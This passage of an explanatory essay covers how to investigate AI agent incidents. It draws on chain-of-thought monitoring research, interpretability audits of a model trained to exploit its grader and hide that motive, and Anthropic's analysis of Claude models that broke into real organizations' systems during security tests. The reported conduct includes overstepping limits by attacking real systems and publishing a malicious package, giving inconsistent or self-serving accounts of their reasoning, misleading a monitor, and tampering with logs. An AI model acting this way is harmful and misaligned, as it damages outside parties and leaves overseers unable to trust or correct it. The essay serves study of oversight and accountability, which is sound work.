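Sinha labeled prompts as exact (`exact_prefix`) or rebuilt (`normalized_replay`), which made it possible to check whether rebuilding had produced a false signal. In a simpler test, distinguishing attacked cases from clean ones, the probe scored 1.000 with exact prompts and 0.999 with rebuilt ones, so rebuilding did not create the signal there. Proposed tool calls were also visible in the records of some early prompts, where they gave away the answer and inflated the results. Sinha removed these calls before the main experiments.

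### Chain of thought as part of the log

An investigator who has the full chain of thought may not need activations to learn why an agent acted. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were usually more revealing. The study calls frontier models generally but not perfectly monitorable, meaning that a reader can usually identify misbehavior from the record.

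A chain of thought can leave out something that drove the decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

That comparison required no access to activations, since deleting a line from the prompt and resampling is also an intervention, and it was enough to show that the system prompt mattered. Descriptions from the internal tools added some detail, suggesting that Claude's activations represented the reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. However, this effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to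 reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called reading the chain of thought promising but warned that its usefulness might not last. Later evidence partly supports the warning. According to OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning.

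OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines why this may be happening. It tracks two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

The ability to work without written reasoning improved as *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to model design also improved this ability. A model that can do a step without writing it out may leave no record of that step in the logs. A weaker refund agent might have to write out which Berg it means before choosing an account, while a stronger one could choose without writing anything.

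A model's control over its written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported low levels of control, which fell further with more training after the initial stage. The results may differ because the studies used different models or kinds of training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

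*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that larger models follow their written steps more closely. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on that reasoning when it does write it out.

Training may also make the written reasoning more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less informative. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it, as when a model writes "I will refund account 4417" without giving a reason for the refund.

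### Do internal tools beat the text?

An auditing game at Anthropic provides some of the best evidence that internal tools can find things that text-based methods miss. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide this motive. The training produced odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other internal tools.

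The verbalizer in this game was a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from knowledge in its own weights rather than from the activation it was describing. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which included documents about the scoring flaws, searching alone worked well and adding the autoencoders did not improve the results.

Several of the other tests don't show an advantage over text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure how informative the descriptions were. They also suggest that asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test might reveal unspoken awareness of being tested, but they caution that the model may notice clues it missed the first time or may not answer honestly.

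Sinha's results support a similar caution. The activations contained a real signal about the next action, but a simple text method found that signal just as well in the words of the prompt. Both detectors needed many labeled examples of similar cases. The shop has only one mistaken refund, so it would first have to generate many more runs with customers who are easy to mistake for one another. It could also use those runs to measure directly how often the note changes the account.

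Internal tools may be most useful for suggesting what to look for when there is only a single strange case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one transcript, Russian appeared in autoencoder descriptions well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

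## Incident investigations and the records they relied on

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had recorded her, but it did not brake in time. Those two facts alone would be consistent with software that failed to detect her in the sensor data, software that detected her but predicted her path wrongly, or faulty brakes.

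The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could tell which it was because the software had also logged how it classified each object and what path it predicted. In its 2019 report on the crash, the board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Each time, it treated her as if she had just appeared, and predicted that she would stay where she was or move along her lane. It never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

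Someone with the sensor recordings and the exact software could probably have recomputed these classifications, but investigators didn't need to because the log recorded them. The entries were easy to read because engineers had given the internal states names such as "bicycle". But the log covers only the software's part in the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management.

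A language model's activations have no such labels, so investigators usually start with its chain of thought. Anthropic did this in July 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems, and six weeks later it withdrew some of its conclusions.

### Break-ins during security tests

The models were taking security tests in which they had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models got into real organizations' systems. The table covers one run per model.

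| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | The model stopped its attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
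| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

In the most worrying run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic was both operator and provider in these tests, so it had the prompts, the tool outputs, the full chain of thought and the weights, about as complete a record as an investigator can hope for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, relied mainly on the transcripts. The report stated that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment.

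A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less certain account. It said the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and it left open whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and identified two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The transcripts of the three runs were the same as in July, and the new conclusions came from reading them more closely and from experiments that used them as starting points.

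### The same evidence in and out of context

Reading the chain of thought was still the main method, though Anthropic states that models do not write down everything that affects their actions. Mythos 5's reasoning treated the tool outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were simulated or real in 27%. It clearly described them as signs of the real internet in only three cases, or 1%. At action 81 it wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but at action 82 it argued that it was in a simulation after all.

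To check whether the model could recognize the evidence, the researchers showed each tool output by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. Something in the context of the original run, rather than a lack of ability, must have led the model to read them differently.

Part of the gap between 79% and 1% has an innocent explanation. The researchers directly asked the copies, but not the original model, whether each output was real. The original model had also read in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

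The internal research model offers a fairer comparison, because it spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether its surroundings were real. In that reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy that was shown each piece on its own classed 66% as real. The gap is smaller but is in the same direction.

### Questions to a paused run

The researchers also cut transcripts off at many points, added a question from a human, and let the model answer. The model is then in nearly the same state as it was at that point in the original run, but its answer is new text, written for a questioner who was not part of that run.

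Mythos 5 was asked at different points in the run whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect. By action 250, the figure had dropped to about 15%.

The harness compacted the context twice during the run. After the first compaction, acknowledgements fell to almost zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, they jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the most likely cause of the jump is a change in its context. Anthropic reports the jumps without explaining them. An investigator could look for the cause by swapping sentences between the old text and the summary and asking the model again, but only if the log contains both versions.

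Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time. Since the answers contradict one another, they cannot all be honest reports of a single belief.

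Opus 4.7's answers about permission were just as inconsistent. When asked whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Neither answer can establish what the model assumed during the attack, when it almost never mentioned permission.

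### Resampling edited transcripts

If Mythos 5 acted because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it act differently. The researchers tested this by resampling from edited transcripts and having another model judge whether Mythos 5 still took the action. In longer continuations, a Claude model made up the tools' responses.

One test started at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. With the original text, the model's reasoning mentioned in about 11% of runs that the target might be real. Adding more signs of a real system to the text raised that share to 88%. Yet the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with either text.

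A blunter edit did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route. It never did so when the tool output began with a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. The results are consistent with a model that stops only when it is certain of doing real harm, but not with the simpler explanation that it acted only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

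Another test added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns before the action | 40% |
| Two turns before | 45% |
| One turn before | 55% |
| Last in the context | 90% |

A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the instruction, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. Finding a rule in the logged prompt is therefore poor evidence that the rule was still influencing the model several steps later.

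The same method gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7. Its behavior depended on permission, which its chain of thought had barely discussed. In the unedited transcript, the model went on to access the real company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed the company was years old left the rate at about 67%. The researchers had expected this because the model already described the company as real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the user cut it to zero.

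The edits and invented tool responses in these experiments may look unnatural to the model. Each restart also keeps everything that happened earlier in the run, so a model may continue an attack partly because its context already contains one.

To avoid the second problem, the researchers built new simulated tests that began from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively. In every harmful run, the model's output had described the situation as at least partly fake, which was correct this time. The tests therefore can't measure how often the models would do the same to systems they took to be real.

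### The run that stopped

In July, the internal research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three. It recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack without being told to. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from isolated runs, but listed this decision among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

The researchers resampled the run from the moment of recognition. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the new runs, so the original outcome, though accurately logged, was unusual.

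How often the model would have stopped eventually is unclear. If every further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of a stop within 100 actions would be

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%.$$

But if the runs that did not stop at first were unlikely ever to stop, the figure would stay close to 5.5%. Anthropic raises both possibilities and does not know which is closer to the truth.

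The model rarely backed off, but the researchers could explain why it sometimes did. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other identifying details look fake, and it always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The real name made it possible for the model to back off, but whether it did in any one run was random.

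Other parts of the same run were typical. When the researchers replayed the model's long deliberation about its surroundings, it concluded in 75% of replays that the surroundings were simulated, as it had in the original run. A transcript looks equally definite at both points, and only resampling showed that this conclusion was typical and the decision was unusual.

This takes a fair number of resamples. If the true rate is 5.5%, an investigator who does 20 runs has about a 32% chance of seeing no stops, and might then wrongly suspect that the log was false or that the setup differed from the original. The investigator would need 53 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

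The researchers also tested an instruction that the original run had lacked, telling the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. When they resampled from the point where the model discovered that its assigned target was offline, it gave up within four turns every time. The missing instruction therefore partly explains the attack, but no log entry would have indicated that anything was missing.

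### Signals in the activations

The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express in its text. The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before a given word. In sentences about the simulation, the activations pointed to words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control.

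Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. The autoencoders sometimes invent details. A description that mentions a "real" payment page might reflect how the page looked rather than whether the model believed it was genuine. It would help to know how often the same signal appears when a model works in a true simulation.

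The researchers also looked for signs of rationalization in 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. They found a stable signal in 103 (4%). One description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". But the model was then writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only have summarized the visible text.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, which depend more on details of the setup. In July, however, the chain of thought misled the company. On the narrower question of what affected the model's actions, the resampling results are better evidence, because they compare the same model at the same point with one thing changed and do not require the model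 to describe itself honestly. A language model graded most of the outputs, so these differences between versions are also more reliable than any single percentage.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

A fuller record can make a reader's judgment worse. The researchers gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of Anthropic's automated monitors, a Claude model that searches logs for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged about half of the actions without the chain of thought but only around 1% with it, apparently because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no harm was being done.

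The effect was reversed in the internal research model's run. The monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and described it in its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, possibly because the actions and tool outputs alone looked like an ordinary exercise. An investigator would benefit from judging the actions first without the model's account of them, and then with it.

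### Causes in the training data

A transcript cannot show why Mythos 5 was so quick to conclude that it was in a simulation, so the researchers searched the records of its training, much of which takes place in simulated environments. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had correctly identified a website or application as fake and used that to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior. This became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not steadily reward it.

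Anthropic also continued training an earlier version of Mythos 5 with more exercises on respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic concluded that leaving such exercises out had probably contributed to the problem, but it found no single root cause.

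### Outside investigators

In this case the company that built the models also chose the experiments and wrote the conclusions. Outsiders have to rely on the company for access and complete records. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, found this in a separate inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI invited the investigators for two days in July. They returned twice in August, first to ask how the datasets had been put together and then to examine a more comprehensive set of transcripts, because the earlier set had gaps.

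Anthropic had a similar problem with its own files. Its first review used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company discovered that incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

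According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Except for the interviews, these methods are close to those Anthropic used on itself.

METR has also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents. The agreement, announced in September, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the account of these runs still comes from Anthropic's own work.

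### What operators are asked to keep

Ezell and colleagues listed useful records before these incidents, most of which would have helped this investigation. They want developers and operators to store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers. For reconstruction, they also want records of the exact model and system version, the seed and the temperature. They ask for change logs, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the fault, and for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

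A log of the target's state is easy to overlook. In the internal research model's run, the assigned target shut down automatically partway through, and the model's search for it led to the attack. The agent's own log shows only that its connections failed, but the reason would be recorded in a log of the target's state.

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also propose secure access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface that exposes the model's internals.

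Companies' own advice is similar but less detailed. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends logging inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. It also warns that attackers may target the logs, which can contain sensitive data. OpenAI has recommended giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, so they can check it afterwards without having to approve every step.

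Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, take a narrower view of what an audit needs. They hold that the unit of audit should be the *policy-relevant action*, such as a payment, a database query or an approval, and not every internal state of the model. A complete audit verdict has five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma).$$

Applied to Anna Berg's refund, the parts would be as follows.

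| Part | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The action | A refund to account 4417 |
| $c$ | The context of the action | The search of the notes, plus any retries or approvals |
| $\nu$ | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | A breach, if refunds must go to the customer who complained |
| $r$ | Who or what was responsible | The agent, its notes, the operator, or a chain of them |
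| $\sigma$ | How well the record is protected | For example, a signed log |

Context can change how an auditor judges an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email with a person's approval. If the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, an auditor cannot tell whether the message was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

A log can also lack the information needed to decide whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose refunds above $100 need a manager's approval and the log has no field for approvals. Nobody can determine from the log whether a $150 refund broke the rule, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, the verdict is "undecidable" if every relevant step lacks a field that the rule requires. None of the prompts in the Claude tests stated which systems were in scope, so a rule against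 leaving the scope would have been hard to check by machine, even with a record of every token.

The final part of the verdict, $\sigma$, matters because both the party that keeps a log and the agent may have reasons to change it. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the Hugging Face inquiry, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that allow only additions, logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, and digitally signed records that an outsider can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

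### Accountability and motives

For many purposes, Nian and colleagues are right that an audit can ignore the model's internal state. The 15 systems installed Mythos 5's package regardless of what the model believed. Their owners needed to know what had happened and when, and Anthropic needed to know that the test environment had an open connection. Tool calls and network records could establish all of this. Likewise, the shop owes the right customer a refund whether the agent misread a note or random sampling led to the error.

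The reason for an action matters more when investigators have to prevent a repeat. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have acted for harmless reasons. A simple filter may be enough to prevent an honest mistake, but a model that intends to get around its restrictions will get around the filter too. The July account of the Claude incidents pointed mainly to better test environments and clearer prompts. The September account added changes to the training of future models. Those changes are more expensive, and a log of actions could not have justified them.

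Investigators can easily find a plausible story about an agent's motives in a long chain of thought, even if it is wrong. Such a story is less likely to change the conclusions of an audit of actions. It makes sense to first establish what the agent did and which rules applied, using records that do not depend on the model's account, and then treat any claim about its reasons as a hypothesis to test by resampling the model. If the model is no longer available, investigators may be unable to test that hypothesis.

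### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

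Amendments to the Act delayed both articles, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. Neither article mentions prompts, chains of thought or activations, so a provider might satisfy both with a log that would not support re-execution. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

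A six-month retention period can also be too short. The fourth Claude incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the transcripts of that incident before anyone knew to look for them.

Ezell and colleagues accept that keeping everything indefinitely would be costly and would invade people's privacy. They propose a default period that operators can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage for riskier work, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. They cite Anthropic's policy as of 2025 as an example of tiered retention. Under that policy, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. They acknowledge that a thorough investigation may be impossible for customers who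 have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. They suggest that strict rules about who qualifies for such agreements could at least reduce some kinds of misuse.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an operator collects, keeps and redacts evidence. Redaction works well for an audit of actions, since an auditor can usually check a refund with "customer A" in place of a name. But it can invalidate a resampling experiment. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the rate at which the internal research model backed off fell from 5.5% to zero. Anyone who resampled from a transcript redacted in this way would have concluded that the model never backs off. Redacting the names in the refund case could cause the same problem, since the agent may have confused the two customers because both are called Berg.

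Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs for incident reports and more complete ones for investigators who ask for them. This would keep the names available for resampling while limiting who sees them. However, the shop would still have the other Berg's account number on file because of a complaint she had no part in. How long the shop needs to keep it depends on how soon mistakes are noticed. Anna Berg will probably notice within weeks that her refund has not arrived, but two of the organizations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.
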